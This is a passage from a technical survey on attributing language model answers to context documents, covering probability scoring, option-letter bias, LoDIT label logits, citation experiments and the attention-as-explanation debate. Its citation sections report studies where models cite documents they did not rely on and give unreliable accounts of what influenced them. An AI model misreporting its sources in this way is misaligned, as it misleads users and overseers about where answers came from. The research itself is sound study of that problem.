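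A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and many strings can express the same claim. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that these strings compete for a limited amount of probability. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option is written as "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

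Their correction divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short generic prompt $x_{\text{domain}}$, such as "the answer is:". The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

This stops a rare phrase from being rejected just because it is rare, but it can overcorrect. Compared with using the raw probability, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy.

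A leave-one-out score has the same form, with the full prompt in the numerator and the prompt without the source in the denominator. If a wording is equally rare under both prompts, its rarity therefore cancels out. But the score can be misleading when removing a source changes which wording is most likely. Suppose the local history leads the model to answer "1932" with probability 0.8 and "It opened in 1932" with probability 0.1. Without the local history, another document that gives the same year makes the full sentence more likely, and the two probabilities swap. The leave-one-out score of "1932" is 2.08, although the model gives the year as 1932 nine times out of ten in both cases.

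For short answers, software can pool the probabilities of different wordings. A system described in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space, does the same for "False", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. Pooling isn't always necessary. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that other wordings can't change which option is most probable if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the top two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the remaining 0.1 isn't enough to reverse their order.

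A paragraph can be worded in too many ways to list. If a document influences the tone of a thirty-token response, removing it might lower the log-probability of each token by 0.1. The total would then fall by 3, even if the model would still state the same facts. Scoring only the tokens that state the claim, such as the year, removes some of this effect, but it still assumes that the model would have written the same preceding words without the document.

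The first token is an especially poor guide to how a long response will end. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that on school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave almost all its probability to one first token, but when forced to start with other tokens from its top twenty, it was correct about as often. A document could therefore strongly affect the first token but hardly affect the final answer.

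Pan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on long answers. They also had the model write new answers after each deletion and measured how similar these were to the originals. With 100 runs per question on HotpotQA, deleting SHAP's top three sentences lowered the log-probability slightly more than deleting the three chosen by Pan and colleagues' own method (0.704 against 0.693). But deleting their method's choices changed the new answers more (a similarity of 0.429 against 0.440). The same reversal occurred with five sentences. The gaps are small and have no margins of error. The similarity measure, BERTScore, compares word vectors rather than claims, so it could rate a sentence with one wrong year as closer to the original than a correct paraphrase.

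### Option letters and written answers

The problem of wording remains even in multiple choice, where the software only has to compare the logits of A, B, C and D. In early chat models, these logits often disagreed with what the model wrote. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter at the first position with the choice in the written response. The two disagreed on 51.4% of questions from the MMLU benchmark for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral. Models often began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. For the Llama model, reading the letters instead of the text lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 34.9%.

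*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that when the answers read from the logits often disagreed with the written answers, the written answers were also more robust to changes in the question, such as typos and reordered options.

Newer models do much better on plain lettered questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three Qwen3 models answered questions about 240 passages, and the most probable letter matched the greedy written answer every time the software could extract one. But the mismatch returned when a prompt contained two tasks. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

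In 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to one still produces a normal-looking forecast, but across the three models these forecasts were no better than chance (AUC 0.493). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615.

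Removing a document may change what the model starts to write. The model might choose the letter for 1932 when the local history is included, but begin to explain that the documents don't give a date when it is removed. The margin between the letters could stay the same, so measuring only the margin would miss this change. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers, the most probable token overall and the text the model generates. They also check that the permitted answers begin with different tokens. If a model splits both years into "193" and a final digit, for example, the first token can't distinguish them.

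A low total probability is a reason for caution, but comparing the answers can still be informative. In another of their tests, the combined probability of "True" and "False" had a median of at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$. Comparing the two still predicted whether the model's own trivia answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.860.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Even when a model answers with a letter, its choice may depend on where the options appear. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same position. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. To separate the effect of the letters from that of the positions, they removed the letters and had models choose between the options' text. For GPT-3.5, this reduced the standard deviation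 of accuracy across positions from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points, so they concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They reversed either the letters or the order of the options and counted how many answers changed. Reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro.

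These results can both be right, because one study measured a lean toward certain options and the other counted changes. Ok and colleagues show how the two quantities fit together. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under every letter. A question whose answer never changes then adds equally to every letter's share of the answers, and only the changing answers can make the shares uneven. This gives

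$$\text{std}(f) = \text{FL} \times \text{std}(g),$$

where $f$ is each letter's share of all answers, FL is the fraction of questions whose answer changes, and $g$ is each letter's share among those questions. Many changes with a slight lean can give the same result as a few changes with a strong one.

A model's preference for an option letter can hide a document's effect on the answer. Suppose the margin of "1932" over "1937" is 0.5 with the local history and −0.5 without it, and that the model's preference adds 1 to the logit of whichever year is option A. If "1932" is A, removing the history lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, and the model picks 1932 both times. If "1932" is B, the margin falls from −0.5 to −1.5, and the model picks 1937 both times. The margin falls by the correct amount in both orders, but the answer never changes. Averaging the margins over the two orders gives 0.5 with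 the history and −0.5 without it, so the answer changes from 1932 to 1937.

Wei and colleagues proposed a similar correction, which multiplies each option's probability in the original order by its probability in the reversed order. In Ok and colleagues' tests, it removed about a third of the answers that changed with the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues proposed dividing out an estimated preference for each letter, which removed almost none of them, though it made accuracy depend less on which letter was correct. Wei and colleagues' correction raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

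Position still matters in recent models, but usually less. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option on MMLU and read the models' written choices. Without reasoning or examples, accuracy varied across positions by 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning helped less in some other languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. When they moved the one useful document among twenty, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 points in English and DeepSeek-V4's by 6.2 in Arabic.

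Individual answers can change even when accuracy stays about the same. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options made no significant difference to accuracy, but it changed 25% to 30% of small models' results, with gains and losses about equal. For frontier models such as GPT-5, it changed 0.5% to 6.2%. Studying the effect of a document therefore requires comparing answers question by question.

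### Scoring the old answer or writing new ones

A graded score is the better outcome measure when the aim is to rank sources or detect small effects. Suppose a second document in the first bridge prompt also contributes 4 of the margin of 6. Removing either document lowers the margin to 2 and leaves the greedy answer unchanged, but removing both lowers it to −2 and changes the answer. A measure that records only whether the answer changes after a single removal would give both documents zero, even though each contributes substantially to the margin.

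Using scores also avoids sampling noise. For a one-token answer, a single run per prompt gives the answer's probability exactly. Estimating the probabilities from sampled answers would take about 30 samples per prompt to distinguish 0.62 from 0.38 by two standard errors, and about 2,300 per prompt to distinguish 0.88 from 0.86.

Generating new answers is the better measure when the question is what a user would have read without the source, especially for long responses, answers that follow written reasoning, and cases where the model might refuse. The experimenter then has to compare the meaning of each new answer with that of the model's original answer, whether or not the original was correct. "It opened in 1932" counts as the same answer as "1932", and the experimenter has to decide in advance whether "the early 1930s" does too.

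Language models seem able to do much of this judging. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models compare free-form responses with a reference answer, and even small recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. The references in that test were correct answers, so we would still need to test whether a judge used for attribution notices a small change, such as a different year in a long paragraph.

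If answers are sampled, the experimenter needs several from each prompt and has to compare how often each claim appears. At a margin of 0.5, two runs of the same prompt would give different years 47% of the time, so a single different answer after removing a document could easily be chance.

When a model's interface doesn't give log-probabilities, researchers can compare only its written answers. *MORABLES* (2025) reported that GPT-4o's interface gave log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while the interfaces for Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 gave none.

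## Reading sources from the logits of document labels

Measuring influence by changing the prompt takes extra runs of the model. In 2025, Albarede and colleagues proposed LoDIT, short for "logits of document identifier tokens", which needs no extra runs. It gives every document a label and reads the labels' logits while the model writes its answer. The researchers state that these logits can "explicitly capture the causal effect of context on answer generation".

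### How LoDIT picks a source

Software first marks each document with one of ten labels, "AA" to "JJ". Each label is a single token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary and rarely appears in ordinary text. In the version that worked best, the label appears both before and after the document. In the bridge example, the local history might be labeled AA and the other two documents BB and CC.

The labels' logits are normally far too low for the model to write a label in its answer. In one of Albarede and colleagues' examples, the correct document's label was not among the 1,000 highest logits, even after training. The software can still record these logits, so each word in a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" gets a score for AA, BB and CC.

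To make these scores useful, Albarede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,312 examples with gold citations, which are the citations a dataset treats as correct. For each answer token, the training minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \sum_k (\ell_k - \hat{\ell}_k)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.25$. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The second pulls each label's logit $\ell_k$ toward a target $\hat{\ell}_k$. The target is 4 if the gold citation names the document and 2 if the document is in the prompt but not cited. It is 0 for randomly sampled documents and −2 for labels that don't belong to any document in the prompt.

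LoDIT cites a document for a sentence if the logit of the document's label is above 3 at more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. If no document qualifies, the software replaces the answer with a refusal.

A fixed cutoff for a raw logit only makes sense because training fixes the level of the labels' logits. Adding 2 to every logit in the vocabulary would not change any word of the answer, but it would raise the logits of the uncited documents' labels from 2 to 4, and LoDIT would then cite every document in the prompt.

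### What the scores measure

Albarede and colleagues tested LoDIT on three question-answering datasets with the Trust-Align benchmark. The benchmark's overall score averages three measures: whether answers are correct, whether the model refuses when the documents don't contain an answer, and whether the citations support the answer. The table gives the overall score, with the citation score in parentheses where the paper reports it.

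| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoDIT | 70.86 (82.69) | 47.63 (41.91) | 48.94 (53.28) |
| Model trained to write citations | 67.83 (84.52) | 43.53 (51.05) | 44.18 (39.91) |
| MIRAGE | 59.01 (52.92) | 29.54 (23.70) | 41.63 (39.47) |
| LoDIT with the original label logits | 55.13 | 25.13 | 30.01 |
| Labels scored by ablation | 50.36 | 26.53 | 29.99 |

LoDIT has the highest overall score on all three datasets. But on ASQA and QAMPARI, it scored higher mainly because more of its answers were correct, and its citations were worse than those of the model that Albarede and colleagues had trained to write ordinary citations. LoDIT was also trained on two datasets that were not in the other model's training data. On ELI5, LoDIT's citations were clearly better.

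Without the fine-tuning, the ASQA score falls from 70.86 to 55.13. Albarede and colleagues call the fine-tuning "debiasing" because language models favor some labels regardless of the documents' content, just as they favor certain option letters. But the fine-tuning also teaches the model which documents to cite, so the drop doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from removing bias and how much from learning to cite. The score also covers answers and refusals, as well as citations.

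Ablation scored 50.36 on ASQA and took 771 milliseconds per query, against 403 for LoDIT. This poor result doesn't show that ablation or other removal methods measure causal influence badly. The paper's formula for ablation compares each label's score with and without the whole context, so it isn't leave-one-out, which scores the answer. Removing the context also removes the labels, so a label's score could change a great deal even if the model had never used the document. The benchmark also doesn't check whether a score predicts what happens when someone removes a document.

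### From relevance to use

The causal claim starts from earlier work on ranking search results. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, gave a model several labeled passages and asked for the label of the most relevant one. The labels' logits then rank all the passages in a single run. Comparing several passages at once also speeds up sorting. For example, one sorting step over nine passages takes two comparisons of four passages each instead of six comparisons of two.

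Even if a label's logit indicates how relevant a document is, it doesn't necessarily indicate how much the document contributed to the answer. Albarede and colleagues infer contribution from relevance, but relevance depends on the document and the question, not on whether the model uses the document. The local history is still relevant if the model gives the year from memory.

The two methods also read the logits in different situations. A ranking prompt is a question about relevance, and the label's logit is part of the model's answer. LoDIT reads the label's logit when the model is about to write a word such as "1932", although the prompt contains no request for a label. Zhuang and colleagues add that their logits indicate a preference among the documents rather than the relevance of any single one. LoDIT, however, compares each label with a fixed cutoff. Fine-tuning can make the labels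 useful for LoDIT, but the evidence for that has to come from tests of the fine-tuned model rather than from ranking results.

Albarede and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions, taken partly from Wallat and colleagues. The cited document must be in the prompt, it must support the statement, and the model must have relied on it causally to write the statement. They acknowledge that their citation metric covers only the first two conditions. Their training also omits the third. They link the targets 4 and 2 to support and the targets 0 and −2 to presence in the prompt, and none reflects how changing a document affected an answer. Both the training and the metric therefore address corroborative attribution rather than the contributive attribution in the claim. *ProvenAI* (2026) avoids this omission by scoring correct answers, correct citations and influence separately. It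 tests influence by removing a document and checking whether the answer or the citations change.

The targets are also the same for every token in a sentence. In "The bridge opened in 1932", the label AA has a target of 4 at both "The" and "1932", although only the year may depend on the local history. Lowering the required share of tokens from 75% to 25% changed the ASQA score only from 70.86 to 69.19. Albarede and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident in its labels. We would also expect it if the model had learned which document to cite for a sentence rather than where each word came from.

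The model computes the logits of the label and the answer from the same final vector $h$, so the local history can affect both. But the document does not influence the year through the label's logit. Suppose "1932" has a logit of 20 and is almost certain, and the label AA has a logit of 4. Lowering AA's logit to 2 would change the probability of "1932" by about one ten-millionth. The later text would also stay the same, because the model never writes the label. Removing the local history would probably lower AA's logit considerably, but that would show the document's influence on its own label, not on the year.

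### Training the labels on the wrong citations

Suppose we train a second copy of the model on the same answers, but with every gold citation moved to the next document in the prompt. Suppose the copy learns these wrong citations and still writes the same answer as the original to every prompt. This is possible because the label logits can change without changing the text. For instance, training only the labels' rows of the output matrix would leave $h$ and all the other logits unchanged.

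Both models answer "1932" with the local history in the prompt and "1937" without it, so the document has the same causal influence in both. But the original model gives the label AA a logit of 4 and the label BB a logit of 2, and the copy has these values swapped. So LoDIT would cite the local history for one model and an unrelated document for the other.

If we instead shuffled the citations at random, the model could learn only the average target logit. With one cited document among five, the squared error is smallest when every label has a logit of (4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 2.4. No document would pass the cutoff of 3, even if the answer depended entirely on one of them.

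So any connection between a label's logit and causal influence comes from the training targets and from what the model had to compute to match them.

### Could the labels still predict causal use?

A defender of LoDIT can accept all this and reply that a good predictor doesn't have to be a cause. To match the gold citation for "1932", the model has to work out which document supports the year. The easiest way may be to reuse the trace that attention left in $h$ when it copied the year from the local history. The label would then track the document's use, even without training on interventions.

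The label logits may detect only which documents support the answer, not which ones the model used. Good citation scores can't rule this out, because support and use usually go together. In the false-date tests by Abbas and colleagues, at least 84% of the decidable claims came from the passages, so a label that only detected support would look like a fairly good measure of use. A useful test needs cases where a document supports the answer but the model didn't rely on it.

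The false-date test can provide such cases. We would first run LoDIT on the original passages and record the labels' logits. We would then change the year to see whether the model follows the passages or repeats "1932" from memory. In the original run, the local history supports "1932" either way. If its label's logit reflects only support, it should be about the same for questions the model answers from the passages and questions it answers from memory, but if the logit reflects use, it should be lower when the model relies on memory.

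The copy with the wrong citations would be a good control, and so would software that checks support without access to the model. Another test could ask about an invented bridge, so that the model couldn't already know the date, and put the date in only one document at a time. Removing each document in turn would show whether the label logits predict which removal changes the answer.

Abbas and colleagues' results give a rough standard for such a test. They compared ten methods for telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The best signal compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context at the token where the date appeared, and had an average AUC of 0.79. The same comparison over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and leave-one-out gave 0.54 to 0.67. This suggests that LoDIT loses information by using one target for the whole sentence. Abbas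 and colleagues point out that even the best signal measures what the model had in memory rather than what it used. LoDIT's labels might do better, but Albarede and colleagues did not test them this way.

### Citations that follow matching words

The citations that models write give some reason to doubt that the logits of document labels show which documents caused the answer. If a model often chooses citations by matching words, training its labels to imitate good citations could teach it the same shortcut.

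Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, citing documents for its answers. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the model again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so they treated a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization.

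In 63% to 70% of cases, the new answer repeated the old statement. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

These are raw rates, and some of the citations might have appeared without the added phrase. In 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, they also ran the same prompts without the phrase and subtracted that citation rate from the rate with the phrase. In one of their examples, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was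 still in the prompt.

When the model had not originally cited a relevant document, adding the phrase led it to cite that document in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI. All three datasets use Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers.

The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because the experiment selected documents that the answer already cited, counting a citation anywhere in the answer gave a rate of 100% without the added phrase. With the phrase, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like severe post-rationalization without the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the phrase accounted for 11% to 20%.

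The control doesn't explain why Khan and Bhuyan found 14% and Wallat and colleagues found 57%. For relevant but uncited documents, the rate without the phrase was zero, so there was nothing to subtract. The two groups also used different models, planted different phrases and counted different answers. For example, Khan and Bhuyan kept the cases where the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

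Three search agents were built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None had a clearly lower rate than the original model, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. This result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on whether the citation named the document that led to the answer.

These experiments show that a few words can change a citation without changing the answer, but they don't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one, or it may have known the answer already. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that citing the altered document could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, because the words are now in it. So the rates don't estimate how often models answer from memory.

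van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model family that LoDIT uses. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a document that stated the answer or an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching between the two runs. Their outcome was the logit of the opening bracket of a citation minus the logit of a period, measured just after the answer.

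The signal at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected this margin, although the question was identical in both runs. In an early layer, the model had apparently marked the name as also appearing in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can decide on a citation by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer.

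They also strengthened the components that promote citations by 20%. This restored more than 90% of the missing citations and had almost no effect on answer accuracy. The logit of a citation can therefore change for reasons that don't affect the answer. But their detailed analysis covered only one model and one sentence pattern, and each prompt contained one document, so it concerns whether the model cites a document rather than which document it cites.

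An experimenter could easily test LoDIT for the same weakness by adding "opened in 1932" to an unrelated passage marked BB and checking whether BB's logit rises above 3 while the answer stays the same.

### Training on measured influence

If training targets determine what a report about sources means, the obvious change is to take the targets from interventions. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CREDIT, which trains the model to end its answer with a written line such as "RELIED ON: your suggested answer" or "RELIED ON: none". CREDIT doesn't read logits, but targets from interventions could also be used for labels.

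The model answers a question with outside information in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1932. It then answers the same question four times without the remark. The remark counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't adopt the suggestion, or if it gave the same answer at least three times without the remark. Zhou and colleagues leave out cases where the model adopted the suggestion and gave the same answer exactly twice without the remark.

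The training method keeps the model's reasoning and answer, replaces only the final line with the measured result, and fine-tunes the model on the corrected text. The training data cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI system.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it credits influential information and how often it doesn't credit non-influential information. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the results for user suggestions on 105 test questions.

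| Model | Before training | After training | Influential suggestions missed after training | Non-influential suggestions credited after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B never credited an influential suggestion. Without special training, eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions in October 2026.

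Zhou and colleagues also ran a real version of the shuffled-citation experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B in the same way but replaced each example's final line with one from another example chosen at random. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the model trained on the correct lines. The two models' answers were about equally accurate, at 53% and 57% with a wrong suggestion and 90% and 86% with a correct one. The gain therefore comes from training on measured influence, not from learning the format of the final line.

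A model could still score well by attributing its answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. This simple rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can't do better than chance. On these answers, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82. LoDIT needs the same kind of comparison to separate agreement with a source from dependence on it.

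Even so, the result doesn't show that the model can observe its own computation. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict influence with an AUC of 0.78, perhaps because some questions are harder than others. Adding the model's statement raised the AUC to 0.87, so the statement contains extra information, but much of the influence is predictable without it. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the model's reports are accurate, but not that it introspects.

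The skill also transfers unevenly. On longer passages written to argue for a wrong answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Qwen3-8B reached only 0.75 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models identified it in only 8% to 9% of cases. The reports barely improved for notes in the system prompt, a type of information absent from the training data. Training on user suggestions alone made the reports worse for other kinds of information.

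LoDIT could use similar targets. Instead of 4 for every cited document, a label's target could depend on how far the margin of "1932" falls when someone removes the document. The labels would then predict the effect of removing each document, and new removals could test those predictions. But if several documents repeated the fact, or the model could answer without the documents, the correct target would be low even for a document the model had copied the answer from. Zhou and colleagues accept the same limit, and by "non-influential" they mean only that the answer didn't change.

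A trained report is useful mainly when rerunning the model is too expensive or impossible, for example when a user has only a single response. Rerunning is more accurate when it is possible. One extra answer without the suggestion agreed with Zhou and colleagues' labels at a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly inflated because that answer was one of the four used to set each label.

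## The debate over attention weights as explanations

Attention weights, like the logits of document labels, come from the run that produced the answer, so reading them takes no extra runs. They also seem more closely connected to the answer, because text elsewhere in the prompt can affect the year only through attention. Each head's weights sum to one, like shares of credit. If 0.7 of a head's weight is on "1932" in the local history just before the model writes "1932", a reader might naturally conclude that the model took the year from there.

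An attention weight sets how much of a position's value vector the head passes on, not how that vector affects the answer's logit. The vector may also contain information that earlier layers brought in from other positions, so a large weight on the position of "1932" isn't necessarily a large weight on the word itself. Most of the debate about these problems began in 2019, with models much smaller than today's.

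### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer weights the hidden states and adds them up, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. They tested the models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

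Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, attention's average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores and from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients. The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores was generally higher, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from irrelevant words could lower the correlations for attention, but the same noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

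They also reasoned that changing the weights should change the prediction. For each text, they searched for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the prediction $\hat y$ almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\bigl(\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha),\ \hat y(x,\alpha)\bigr) \le \epsilon.$$

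JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, TVD is the total variation distance, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. In one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Very different weights that gave nearly the same output existed for many texts, but not for most patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words decided those cases.

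This can happen if the encoder spreads the negative sentiment so widely that every hidden state, taken alone, gives log-odds of −4.6 for a positive review. Any attention weights that sum to one then also give −4.6, or a probability of 0.01. The word "waste" may still have caused the prediction by changing all the hidden states before the attention layer. The original weights don't show this, and the new weights don't show that the prediction came from "was."

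The results for simpler models support this account. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

### Erasing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the model, not which of the original words matter. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would shrink in a way the model never encountered in training.

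Serrano and Smith's models sorted texts into five or ten classes. In models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, only erasing the top sentence changed it. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same signal. Repeated evidence causes the same problem for leave-one-out.

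They therefore erased items one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the model's predicted class changed. If another order needed fewer erasures, the attention ranking had missed a smaller set of items that mattered. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, it needed fewer erasures than the attention ordering for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ordering did.

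Without an encoder, ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better, and erasing far fewer items changed the predicted class. Results for convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbors, fell in between. This is further evidence that recurrent encoders spread information across positions. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a weaker claim than the one in the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

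### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. For a 179-word review, the search can adjust 179 numbers and has to preserve only one output, so its success is not surprising.

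Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on single-layer LSTMs for two-class tasks. The first test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. The attention layer was barely needed there, so those datasets are of little use for testing whether attention explains the model's predictions. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

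The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights for those cases are less striking.

The third test gives fixed weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows the model's F1 scores on the diabetes and anemia records and on two sets of movie reviews, SST and IMDb.

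| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and do identify words that are useful for the task. But the LSTM may not have relied on those words, just as a language model may answer from memory even when a document in its context supports the answer.

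The adversarial LSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending differently, using the loss

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. On all four datasets, the new model's attention differed from the original's by an average JSD of more than 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69, with almost no loss in F1. Consistent alternatives therefore exist, although they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found for single texts.

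Changing the attention weights inside a fixed model shows whether its output depended on where the last layer attended. Finding a second model that makes the same predictions with different attention weights shows that more than one attention pattern is compatible with those predictions, but each pattern could still be faithful to its own model. I think the first experiment comes closer to answering the causal question, provided the altered weights don't give the output layer inputs too different from those it saw in training.

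Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention could provide an explanation without providing the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of another attention pattern is no objection, and the right test is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they agree that their results should make researchers cautious. Attention may not meet even the weaker standard. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human studies on tasks where attention did correlate with feature importance, and still concluded that it was unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it.

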